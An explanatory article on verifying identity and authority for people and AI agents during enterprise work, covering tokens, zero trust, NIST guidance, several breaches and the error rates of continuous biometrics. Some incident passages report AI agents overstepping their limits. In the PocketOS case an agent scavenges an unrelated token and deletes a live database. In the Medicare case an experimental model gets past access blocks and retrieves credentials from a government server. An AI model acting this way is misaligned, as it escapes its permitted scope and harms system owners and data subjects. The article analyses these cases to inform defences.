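# Runtime identity assurance for people and AI agents in enterprise systems

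## What it means to verify identity while work is under way

Runtime identity assurance is the practice of establishing, while work is under way, who is acting in a computer system, for whom, and with what authority. Organisations have mostly settled these matters at login. After a user logs in, the company's systems treat them as authenticated for a period called a session, and take whatever arrives from their browser during that time as their own doing. This works tolerably for a person at a desk, so long as nobody steals the session. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools and data. Checking identity only at login works less well for agents, because nobody knows at that point what an agent will be doing an hour later.

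For example, an employee in an accounts department asks an invoice agent to review supplier invoices and pay one, up to $5,000, from a supplier on the company's approved list. The invoice agent reads the invoices, picks the one that is due, and hands the payment to a payment agent, which sends an order to the company's payment service. When the service receives the order, the employee is away from the keyboard, has never dealt with the payment agent, and may not know that it exists.

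### Identification, authentication, authorization and delegation

Identification determines which principal a request concerns. A principal is a person, agent or service that can hold an identity and receive permissions. Its identifier might be a username, a staff number or an entry in a register of agents. An identifier alone does not prove that a request came from that principal, since anyone can type a colleague's username.

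Authentication checks that a principal is who or what it claims to be. For people, according to current guidelines from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, this means verifying that the claimant controls one or more authenticators, such as a password or a security key. This gives reasonable assurance only that today's visitor is the same one who came before. The link to a named person comes from whatever checks the company made when it opened the account. A program can also authenticate, typically with its own secret key, and a verifiable identity given to a running program is called a workload identity.

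Authorization is deciding whether a principal may perform a given action. The payment service can verify the accounts employee's identity and still refuse the payment because the employee has no permission to pay that supplier.

Delegation means giving another principal part of one's own authority while both remain identifiable. If the employee instead gives the agent a password, the payment service can't distinguish the agent from the employee, and the log will show that the employee made the payment. This is called impersonation, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes it as already a common way of getting agents to work. They argue that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them.

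The employee delegates a grant, which is the authority to do a task within set limits and conditions. Here the grant covers one payment of up to $5,000 to an approved supplier. When the invoice agent passes work on, the authority should stay the same or narrow. This is usually called attenuation. For example, the payment agent needs to pay one bill and doesn't need to read the others.

### One login, from credential to service

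Suppose that the same employee, with no agents involved, opens the accounting application and pays an invoice by hand. A typical sequence runs like this:

1. The application sends the browser to the company's identity provider, the service that handles logins. The employee enters a username and password and touches a security key.
2. The identity provider checks these and sends the application a signed message with the name of the account and the time of the login.
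3. The application generates a random secret and stores it in the browser as a cookie. The browser sends the cookie back with every later click, and the application recognises the employee by it.
4. To reach the payment service, which is a separate program, the application obtains an access token: a short piece of data that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. The token typically contains the account, the service it is meant for, a broad permission such as "create payments", and an expiry time.
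5. The payment service checks the token's signature, intended recipient, expiry time and permission. If they are in order, it pays.

Only the login at the identity provider tests the person, while every later check tests possession of a secret. Under NIST's current rules, a session continues on the basis of a session secret, which the host issues at authentication and may refresh during the session. The application therefore treats whoever holds the session cookie as the employee. NIST's earlier explanatory text, *Session Management*, concludes that hijacking a session does as much damage as a failure of authentication. Sessions have a maximum lifetime, after which the user must log in again, so an ordinary system rechecks the person mainly when the session expires.

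An access token is even weaker evidence that the user is present. The 2017 edition of the guidelines, reproduced in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Session Management*, forbids services from treating a token alone as a sign of the user's presence, and notes that a token may stay valid long after the session has ended and the user has left. This is partly deliberate, because a payment run that starts at midnight has to work without anyone logging in. But it also means that if the employee logs out at noon, the accounting application can still use its token to pay invoices at three.

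Many access tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A sender-constrained token works only with a secret key held by its rightful user, so it is much less useful to a thief. But possession of the key doesn't show the payment service whether the employee has since left the company, or whether anyone wanted this invoice paid.

Jacob Connell, an engineer at the security firm Quorum Cyber, describes the result in Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are triggering a rethink of enterprise identity*. Traditionally, a token could be replayed until it expired, sometimes for days, and the platform never rechecked whether anything important had changed. He would still require a valid token, but each time a program presents it, he would also check whether the account is still active, whether the location has changed unexpectedly, and whether the device is still in good order. This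 is a practitioner's opinion without measurements, but the gap he describes follows directly from the five steps above.

### Zero trust

Companies used to trust a request from an office computer more than the same request from outside their network. NIST Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), describes the alternative. Under zero trust, a request gains no trust from its network location. A request from inside the office gets the same scrutiny as one from a café, and the system decides whether to grant access by evaluating each request on current evidence.

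In the standard, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision by opening, refusing or cutting the connection. When the payment agent sends its order, the enforcement point (such as a gateway in front of the payment service) holds the order and passes the details to the decision point, which checks them against the company's policy and returns an answer. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022), a draft guide to building such systems, lists the evidence the decision point usually uses: the requester's identity and role, the health and credentials of the device, and the sensitivity of the resource.

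How often this happens is less settled than the slogan "never trust, always verify" suggests. In the draft guide, a request that satisfies the policy opens a secure session, and continuous risk assessment then maintains access. The networking company Tetrate, summarizing the standard, describes decisions as "bounded in time (per-session or even per-request)". So a company could follow zero trust in good faith, decide once when the payment agent connects, and let forty payments through on that decision. Whether anything stops the payments partway through depends on which signals reach the decision point in the meantime.

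The quality of the evidence matters as much as the frequency of checks. If the payment agent is using the employee's own credentials, the evidence shows a healthy laptop and an authorised member of the accounts staff, so the decision point will approve the request however often it checks.

### What a check on the payment must establish

Before transferring the money, the payment service (or the decision point acting for it) needs answers to five questions. An ordinary access token provides better answers to some than to others.

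| Question | Answer in the invoice case | What an ordinary access token shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which person? | The accounts employee | The account, but not whether the employee is present or still in the job |
| Which agent? | The payment agent, working for the invoice agent | At best a registered application; nothing if the agent uses the employee's login |
| Under what grant? | One payment, up to $5,000, to an approved supplier | Often only a broad permission to create payments |
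| For what purpose? | To settle the invoice that is due | Nothing |
| Does the grant still stand? | Yes, if nobody has used it up or withdrawn it | The expiry time |

Connell proposes treating the user, the running agent, the tool it calls and the delegated token as separate but linked identities. In this "chain of identity", the language model is one component and never the final authority. Such a chain could show the payment service that the order came from the payment agent, acting on behalf of the invoice agent, which was acting on behalf of the employee.

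Purpose is harder to verify because no key or signature establishes it. In a prompt injection attack, text placed in material an agent reads can make it follow an outsider's instructions. Suppose such text in one of the invoices leads the agents to try to pay the wrong bill. Every identity check at the payment service would still pass, because the request would come from the right agent, acting for the right person under a genuine grant, with an amount below $5,000 and a supplier on the approved list.

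The grant allows only one payment, but a token that permits payments is still valid after the first, so some system has to record that the agents have used up the grant. That system, or another, also has to be notified if the employee changes their mind. Revocation, the withdrawal of a credential or a grant before it expires, has no effect on a service that checks only the expiry time.

### An older idea with a vendor's name

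Software companies sell much of this as "runtime identity". Ping Identity's *What Is Runtime Identity?* defines the term as an approach that makes access decisions in context at the moment of each action, instead of only at the start of a session. That definition adds little to the 2020 zero trust standard, and the company itself calls the approach a natural evolution of existing models. Despite the name, the definition mostly describes authorization, and Ping Identity says that authentication continues as before. The approach does go further in emphasizing agents as principals that should hold narrow, explicitly delegated authority and never inherit a user's full permissions.

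Standards writers tend to agree that the problems are old. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports from a San Francisco meeting of the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, that its community has worked on authentication, authorization and delegation for decades. She says AI brings back the "less adequately resolved" problems at greater speed and scale. Fisher and Galluzzo largely agree, but they grant that agents add something new, because an agent with broad access may try several unpredictable routes to its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, puts more emphasis on what is missing, and lists access control at scale and delegated authority among the long-term questions that highly autonomous agents raise.

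### NIST's concept paper and what it leaves out

The fullest official list of open questions is in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The NCCoE released the draft in February and invited comments until 2 April on a possible demonstration project.

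They ask what information an agent's identity must contain, whether it should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries. They also ask what would count as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Their other questions are how to keep tamper-proof logs of an agent's actions and intent, how to trace those actions back to a human authorization, and how to prevent prompt injection or limit the harm afterwards.

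They ask the most questions about authorization. They ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action or convey what it intends, and whether policy can change when an agent gains a new tool. If an agent combines data from several sources, they ask how sensitive the combination is and whether the user may see it. They also ask how to set "least privilege", the minimum access a task needs, for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

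That last question looks like the hardest. In the invoice case, the company can easily set the $5,000 limit in advance, but it can't easily list the files the agent will need, because a disputed price might require checking an old contract that the employee never thought of. The work stops if the company grants access to too few files, but granting access to the whole archive would barely limit what the agent can read.

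Booth and colleagues look first to existing standards for answers. OAuth handles authorization through tokens, and OpenID Connect adds authentication on top of it. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. They also list the Model Context Protocol and Next Generation Access Control. The Model Context Protocol connects AI models to outside tools and data and relies on OAuth. Next Generation Access Control represents users, objects and policies in a single graph.

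Although its questions are broader, the project concentrates on agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. The candidate uses are office work, security analysis and software development. This initial effort excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although later rounds could cover public-facing agents or those of individuals. The two agents in the invoice case are in scope as long as both belong to the company. A supplier's billing agent that wrote to the invoice agent about a late payment would be out of scope. Consumers' agents pose a related difficulty, according to Fisher and Galluzzo, because a company has little or no control over their identity and may struggle to tell them from human beings.

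The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for the 10 November conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, in September, and followed the August blog post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. Its title uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper had "AI". The centre accepts further feedback on a rolling basis. In November 2026 the demonstration was still only planned, and the centre had not yet drafted the project description that comes before it.

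## What goes wrong after a successful login

In most of the incidents below, the first check worked as designed. Afterwards, somebody stole the token it had produced, the person who had passed the check turned out to be an impostor, or a legitimate agent did something nobody had asked for. These problems need different remedies because each leaves different traces for a later check to find.

### The stolen Drift tokens

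Drift is an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. A business approves the connection once, and after that Drift presents tokens to Salesforce without anyone logging in. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen copies of those tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the theft for Google. Their report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, dates it from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's system, then exported records in bulk. One query could return up to 10,000 support cases at a time. The investigators think the attacker mainly wanted more credentials, because they saw the attacker search the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and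 tokens for the data service Snowflake. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The check that passed was each customer's original approval of Drift, which was valid because they had meant to connect that application. Investigators did not trace the problem to a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The problem was that an attacker now held Drift's tokens. Short expiry times alone might not have helped, because the attacker also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens without another login. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens. Eight days later Google established that the attacker had also used Drift's email tokens to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

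A later check could have used several signs that the requests weren't coming from Drift. Larsen and colleagues list 20 network addresses that the attacker used, 18 of them exit points of the anonymity network Tor. Some requests carried the program name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which is unusual for a chat agent. If Salesforce had compared each request with Drift's usual addresses and programs, it could have refused the attacker's requests or at least raised an alarm.

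But the investigators compiled this list afterwards, and a more careful thief could have rented an ordinary server and copied Drift's program name. The bulk exports would have been harder to disguise. A sender-constrained token would have been a stronger barrier, unless the thief had also stolen the key.

### When the wrong person passes the first check

Impostors are harder to catch later, because all the later evidence agrees with the original mistake.

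Attackers can obtain valid credentials through a help desk. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, the cleaning products company Clorox alleged that an attacker had phoned its help desk two years earlier, asked for new credentials and received them without proving any identity. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant, the contractor that ran the help desk, disputes responsibility. On Clorox's account, the login system worked as designed, since the attacker entered a correct password. Another safeguard would have been useful just after the reset, such as calling the employee back on a number already on file or withholding sensitive access from the account for a day.

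Deepfaked calls can bypass the login system altogether. Hong Kong police reported in early 2024 that an employee of a multinational company, later named as the engineering firm Arup, had sent about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) in 15 transfers. The employee was following instructions from a video conference and recognized the faces and voices of the finance chief and other colleagues, all of whom were fake. Rechecking the employee's identity would not have stopped the fraud, because the employee was genuine and had authority to make payments. A call to the finance chief through a separate channel probably would have prevented the transfers.

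When an employer hires a remote worker under a false identity, the mistake comes before the first login. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice announced a 102-month prison sentence for an Arizona woman who had helped North Korean IT workers get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. She kept the employers' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States.

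Each of those workers could pass an ordinary login every morning because the password was right, the laptop belonged to the company, and the address was American. The same person logged in each day, but that person was an impostor. To catch this, an employer has to recheck that the person using the account is who they claim to be, for instance by comparing a live face with an identity document, or look for signs that somebody is operating the laptop from elsewhere.

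### The deleted database at PocketOS

An AI agent may cause harm even when no thief or impostor is involved. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and hosted its database with Railway. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a private area for testing code. When it hit a credential mismatch, it searched through unrelated files rather than stopping, found a Railway token and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

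Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, says in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that the company had created this token only to add and remove web domains, and that nothing had warned him it could also delete production data. Abdelwahab largely confirms this in Railway's own article, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the token was long-lived and had the broadest access Railway offers, covering everything in the customer's account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the narrower choices obvious.

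The token check correctly passed, because the token was real and permitted deletions. But a different program was now using it, for a purpose unrelated to web domains. Railway could have stopped this by deciding separately whether to allow the deletion of a live database. It already treated deletions separately when people made them through the dashboard, giving them 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the same request through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface, and it recovered the customer's data.

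Abdelwahab recommends that agents instead connect through Railway's newer service, which issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and offers a fixed set of tools. This should reduce the damage. He also claims that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is too strong, since an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The other case involved an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating in June 2026 without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had given it the task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model then found a way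 into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

The agent never had to log in to Services Australia's server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reproduces the email in which OpenAI told the agency that the model had made the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, "without a private account or password". The check that passed was at OpenAI, where staff had given a known agent a legitimate task and internet access. The agent's conduct changed about midway through the task. Services Australia could have fixed the flaw in its server, but rechecking identities would not have protected an interface that is open to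 everyone.

OpenAI had better chances to intervene. Before the agent turned to Medicare, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The AI Incident Database also lists reports that the agent got past repeated access blocks. A monitor that paused any run after several refusals might have stopped this run before it reached the portal, or soon after. OpenAI says it has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

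In practice, even OpenAI, which ran the agent, took months to report what it had done, and had to correct its account. The breach took place in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency to say there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

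The same review found two smaller cases involving exposed credentials. OpenAI agents found an exposed access key at a Victorian health agency and used it to query the agency's reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear whether that information was meant to be accessible. In New South Wales, a public crime map supplies credentials to every visitor's browser, so checking them reveals very little about the visitor. A model that used the map received configuration details and operational logs along with the public data.

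### Four bad habits

The August 2026 NIST blog post describes habits found in several of these cases, including sharing credentials with an agent, so that it impersonates its user. This matters most for payments and health records, where an organisation may later have to prove that a particular person authorised a transaction.

Another problem is giving agents keys that last for months. Like a bearer token, a static key works for whoever holds it, and people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. NIST adds that companies commonly run short-lived agents but don't always realise that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived. PocketOS, for example, had a long-lived key in a file.

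Broad access makes both habits worse. Many companies still assign permissions by role, and people accumulate them as they change jobs. An employee might never notice most of these permissions, but an agent is more likely to try them. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may gain further access by exploiting a vulnerability or picking up an orphaned credential, which nobody manages any more. This is roughly what happened at the Medicare portal and at PocketOS.

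The last of the four problems is running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account. Developers like the convenience, but this practice combines the other problems, since the agent impersonates the user, can do whatever the user can do, and may never appear in a central register of agents. NIST expects the practice to continue and recommends confining such agents to a sandbox, a part of the computer where they can run code without reaching everything else.

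### How common the habits are

Nobody publishes a count of agents running under borrowed identities. Most of the available figures come from surveys run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, and paid for by companies that sell identity security. The table gives one result from each of four surveys. The first is from the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), the second from Baron's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), the third from another Cloud Security Alliance announcement, and the fourth from Strata Identity's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026).

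| Sponsor | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oasis Security | 383 | 78% have no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities |
| Aembit | 228 | 43% use shared service accounts for agents; 31% let agents run under a person's identity |
| Token Security | 418 | 82% have AI agents in their systems that they did not know about |
| Strata Identity | More than 285 | 18% are highly confident that their identity systems can manage agents |

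The survey for Oasis came out in January 2026, based on answers the Cloud Security Alliance collected the previous August and September. It found that 24% of organisations take more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after it may have leaked, and 30% take more than a day even to assess a serious leak. Only 14% have fully automated the creation and removal of AI identities, and 27% do it entirely by hand. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a very fast revocation would come too late for an accident like that.

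Baron has the most detailed survey data on how agents identify themselves. Respondents could choose several answers, and 52% said their agents use a workload identity, while 36% said they give an agent its own identity. A third didn't know how often their agents' credentials change, and 9% said rarely or never. Most respondents (74%) agreed that agents often receive more access than they need.

These numbers deserve some suspicion. Oasis helped write the questionnaire it paid for, and so did Token Security. The results also depend on how the answers are grouped. In the Oasis survey, 79% had "low or moderate" confidence in preventing attacks, which the headline describes as feeling ill-equipped. Baron instead groups "moderate" with "high", and reports that 57% have moderate or high confidence in their agents' identities and access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations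 Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) announces Baron's results with a figure of 68%, which includes everyone who couldn't tell agents from humans "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they can trace an agent's action back to whoever or whatever started it.

Respondents also seem not to have shared a definition of an agent. In Baron's results, 18% of organisations use no AI agents, yet only 15% have none in production, which is impossible if everyone answered both questions and understood them the same way. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) reports that most respondents to the Oasis survey counted service accounts, keys and chatbots as AI identities.

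Each survey response records what one employee believes about a whole company, and nobody inspected the systems. The results also cannot show how often shared accounts led to incidents, or whether companies with better habits had fewer incidents. They do make it plausible that the habits NIST describes are widespread, but I would not rely on any single percentage.

### Old faults, or new ones?

Many security specialists, including those at NIST, would say that almost none of this is new. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes from the Oasis survey that AI magnifies existing risks without creating an entirely new kind of identity. The announcement of the Token Security survey includes the opposite view, that agents are a new type of identity for which "legacy controls don't work", though Token Security has an obvious interest in that being true.

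The reply is correct for several of the cases. Drift is an AI product, but its AI played no part in the theft, which could have happened to any application with stored tokens. People were talking their way past help desks long before deepfakes existed. A human attacker could have used the security flaw in the Medicare portal. A delay on deletions would have protected PocketOS from a tired engineer's mistake as well as an agent's.

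It is less complete for what the agents did. Ordinary software that can't find a file or log in reports an error and stops, but both of these agents looked for another way. That changes the value of old precautions. A forgotten key in a folder used to be dangerous mainly if an intruder got in, but an agent already has access to the system and may search for such keys.

Even a token chosen according to good practice can allow more than its task requires. PocketOS would have been safer with one of Railway's narrower tokens, but as Abdelwahab describes them, the workspace and project tokens limit where a token works, and he mentions no way to limit one to managing domains. If PocketOS needed to change the domains of its live service, a token for that project might still have been able to delete the live database.

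The same problem could occur in the accounts department. Suppose the invoice agent finds a $9,000 bill, which is above its $5,000 limit, and then comes across the finance director's key in a shared folder. If it pays with that key, the payment service receives a valid credential with enough authority and doesn't apply the agent's limit.

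## Rechecking the person during a session

A company can recheck an employee after login in three ways: end the session on a timer and require a new login, ask for new proof of identity when the employee tries something sensitive, or have software continuously compare the employee's face or behaviour with a stored record. These methods work best against a colleague who sits down at an unlocked laptop, and less well against a thief with a stolen session cookie. They don't protect against stolen tokens that a program uses with no person present, as in the Drift theft.

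### Logging in again on a timer

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63, fourth edition, 2025) require periodic reauthentication to confirm that the user is still there. An overall timeout runs from the last authentication, and an inactivity timeout runs from the user's last activity. The session must end when either expires.

The limits depend on how strong the login was. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* defines three levels, abbreviated AAL:

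| Level | What the login needs | Longest session | Longest idle period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor, such as a password | 30 days (recommended) | No limit required |
| AAL2 | Two different factors | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| AAL3 | Two factors, including a phishing-resistant key that nobody can copy from its hardware | 12 hours (mandatory) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

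Only the 12-hour limit is a firm maximum, but an organisation following the guidelines must set some overall limit at every level. When the employee returns to the accounting application after a long lunch, they may need only a password or a fingerprint at AAL2, provided the browser still holds the session secret and the overall limit hasn't passed. At AAL3, they would have to repeat the full login.

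A timer limits how long a thief can use a stolen session, but 24 hours is long enough to pay a fraudulent invoice. The inactivity timeout may not help at all, because any activity by the thief resets it.

With single sign-on, one login opens many applications, but the accounting application and the identity provider keep separate sessions. If the application's session expires while the identity provider's is still running, the identity provider may confirm the employee's identity without authenticating them again. NIST therefore makes the application responsible for deciding whether the last authentication was recent enough.

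### Fresh proof for a sensitive request

Step-up authentication means asking for stronger or fresher proof of identity before a sensitive action. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, also known as RFC 9470, standardised the messages that a service uses to ask for it. Suppose the accounts employee logged in at nine and tries to pay an invoice by hand at three, and the payment service wants a login from the last five minutes:

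1. The accounting application sends the payment order with its access token.
2. The payment service reads in the token that the employee last authenticated six hours ago. It refuses the order with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and adds `max_age=300`, the permitted age of the login in seconds. It can also add `acr_values`, a list of the kinds of authentication it will accept.
3. The application sends the employee's browser to the identity provider with the same requirements.
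4. The identity provider prompts the employee, who touches a security key. It then issues a new token that records when and how the employee authenticated.
5. The application repeats the order with the new token.
6. The payment service checks the new details and pays.

A token's authentication time is separate from its expiry time and stays the same when a program renews the token, so a renewal can't make an old login look fresh. In Bertocci and Campbell's sample token, the user logged in two seconds before the token was issued, and the token stays valid for about 47 minutes. A service that checked only the expiry time would accept the token for that whole period, while one that required a login within the last five minutes would ask the user to log in again five minutes after the login.

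The standard doesn't specify when a service should ask for further authentication. A company could set requirements that its users can't meet, or prompt them so often that they stop reading the prompts. To avoid endless loops, the identity provider should return an error if it can't provide the requested kind of authentication. Bertocci and Campbell also warn that a malicious service could trigger prompts for its own ends, and that a challenge may show an attacker which users have special privileges and are therefore worth targeting.

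A more basic limit is that the new token shows that the employee just authenticated, but doesn't name the invoice. Malicious software on the laptop could wait for the employee to touch the key and then use the token for another payment. Preventing that requires approval of the particular action, which is a separate problem.

### Recognising the person continuously

Continuous authentication is meant to detect a change of person between logins. NIST calls it session monitoring and treats it as optional. The signals may include typing rhythm, location, network address, and device and browser characteristics. Phones can also measure gait with their motion sensors, though this is of little use while someone is sitting at a desk. None of these signals counts as an authentication factor under NIST's guidelines or raises a session's assurance level.

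*Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz, 2026) describes a complete system that checks the user's face once a second. At enrolment, each user followed a moving dot with their nose, and the system kept 50 images of the face from different angles. A neural network converts each image into a list of 512 numbers, so that pictures of the same face produce similar lists. During use, the system converts each new camera frame in the same way and measures how similar its list is to those of the enrolled images.

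One bad frame shouldn't lock anyone out, so the system keeps a running trust score, which starts at 1 after a successful login. If $Z_t$ is the similarity of the latest frame, the new trust score is

$$X_t = wX_{t-1} + (1-w)Z_t, \qquad w = e^{-1/45} \approx 0.978.$$

Each frame therefore contributes only about 2% of the new score. If the camera finds no face, the score decays from 1 to the threshold of 0.5 in 42 seconds. The device locks when the score drops below the threshold, and the user needs a PIN, password or fingerprint to unlock it. A company could choose a milder response, such as asking for a security key or alerting support staff.

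Systems based on typing or mouse movement follow the same steps but use different features. For typing, these are mainly how long each key stays down and how long the user takes to reach the next one. For a mouse, they include the path, speed and position of the cursor.

### Error rates and what they hide

The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' attempts that a system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

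The equal error rate is convenient for comparing methods, but a company wouldn't normally choose the threshold that produces it. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026), a study of a sensor glove, therefore also reports the false rejection rate at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, as a better guide to real use.

Palmetshofer and colleagues tested their face system on 25 people aged 20 to 64. In three-minute writing exercises on a phone and a laptop, the system falsely locked out only 2 of the 25 people, both on the laptop in poor light. Then 24 of them recorded themselves using their own phones in daily life. The system would have locked out the owner in 27 of 121 five-minute recordings, or 22.3%. In 21 of those 27, the face was partly hidden or outside the picture, for instance because the person was eating.

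The researchers simulated takeovers by joining recordings of different people, and the system locked out every impostor. In the everyday recordings, this took 9 seconds on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduced false lockouts to 10 of 121 recordings but increased the time to lock out an impostor to 20 seconds. None of the impostors tried to avoid detection, so the test doesn't show how well the system would catch those who do.

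Mouse movement gives more variable results. In *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, Li, Devlen and Hou (2026) turned runs of 125 mouse movements into images and trained vision models to recognise the user. On four public datasets of 10 to 28 people, their best methods had equal error rates from 0.59% to 12.70%.

Much of that range probably comes from differences in test conditions. On one dataset, the equal error rate was 5.21% when the impostors were other users from the training data and 12.70% when they were strangers, who are the more realistic threat to a company. The 0.59% rate came from people using their own devices, with training and test data from the same sessions, so the model may have partly recognised the devices.

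Another problem with typing is that the way people type changes over time. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 85 people typed 40 short passwords in weekly sessions for eight weeks. The best of four methods had an equal error rate of 14.6% in the week of enrolment and 25.5% seven weeks later. The worst method's rate rose from 27.2% to 37.1%. When set to accept only 1% of impostors, all four methods rejected most genuine attempts.

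A short password contains less information than a page of prose, and *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower equal error rate, 10.05%, for free typing. Even so, limiting false acceptance to 5% meant rejecting about 16% of genuine samples. In both studies, typing falls far short of NIST's standard for biometrics used at login, which requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group and recommends rejecting fewer than 5% of genuine attempts.

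Most of these results also assume an impostor who behaves normally. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026), on devices that inject keystrokes, cites earlier findings that even simple imitation of typing can substantially increase false acceptance, and that attackers are more dangerous if they have recordings of the victim's keystroke timing. *ActReal* (2026) tested synthetic touch and motion input on phones against detectors designed to catch it. The detectors did better when they judged whole sessions instead of single actions, but they still accepted more than half of the attack sessions.

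### False alarms across a company

Suppose a company checks each of its 10,000 employees once a minute during an eight-hour day, with a false rejection rate of 0.1%. That is 480 checks per person and 4.8 million in total, which produce 4,800 false alarms a day. If support staff spent five minutes on each, they would need 400 hours a day. If there were also one real takeover a day, and it raised exactly one alarm, 4,800 of the 4,801 alarms would be false.

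The measured rates are far higher than 0.1%. At the 10.05% that Dibya and colleagues found for free typing, the same schedule would produce 482,400 false alarms, or about 48 per employee per day. If the face system falsely locked out employees as often as it did the phone users, about 21 of the 96 five-minute periods in a working day would contain a false lockout.

Raising an alarm only after several failures in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if failures were independent. With independent failures at the 0.1% rate, three in a row would have a probability of one in a billion, and the whole company would get a false alarm roughly once in seven months. In practice, successive checks share the same person, keyboard, lighting and posture, so an employee with a bandaged hand who fails at 10:00 will probably fail again at 10:01 and 10:02.

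Whether the errors are independent also affects who gets the alarms, though not the expected total of 4,800. If every check had the same independent 0.1% chance of failing, about 3,800 employees would get at least one alarm a day. If instead 100 employees had a false rejection rate of 10% and the others had a rate of zero, the average would still be 0.1%, but those 100 people would get about 48 alarms each a day.

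Even with a false acceptance rate of 10%, an impostor who happens to type like the employee may pass all 60 checks in an hour, because the same resemblance affects every check. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treated repeated attempts by one participant as related. Counting each attempt as separate evidence would have made their results look too precise.

Combining signals can reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other. Suppose a typing check and a mouse check each reject 1% of genuine attempts and accept 10% of impostors, with independent errors. For the same 4.8 million checks, the results depend on the rule:

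| Rule | False rejection | False acceptance | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one signal alone | 1% | 10% | 48,000 |
| Raise an alarm only if both fail | 0.01% | 19% | 480 |
| Raise an alarm if either fails | 1.99% | 1% | 95,520 |

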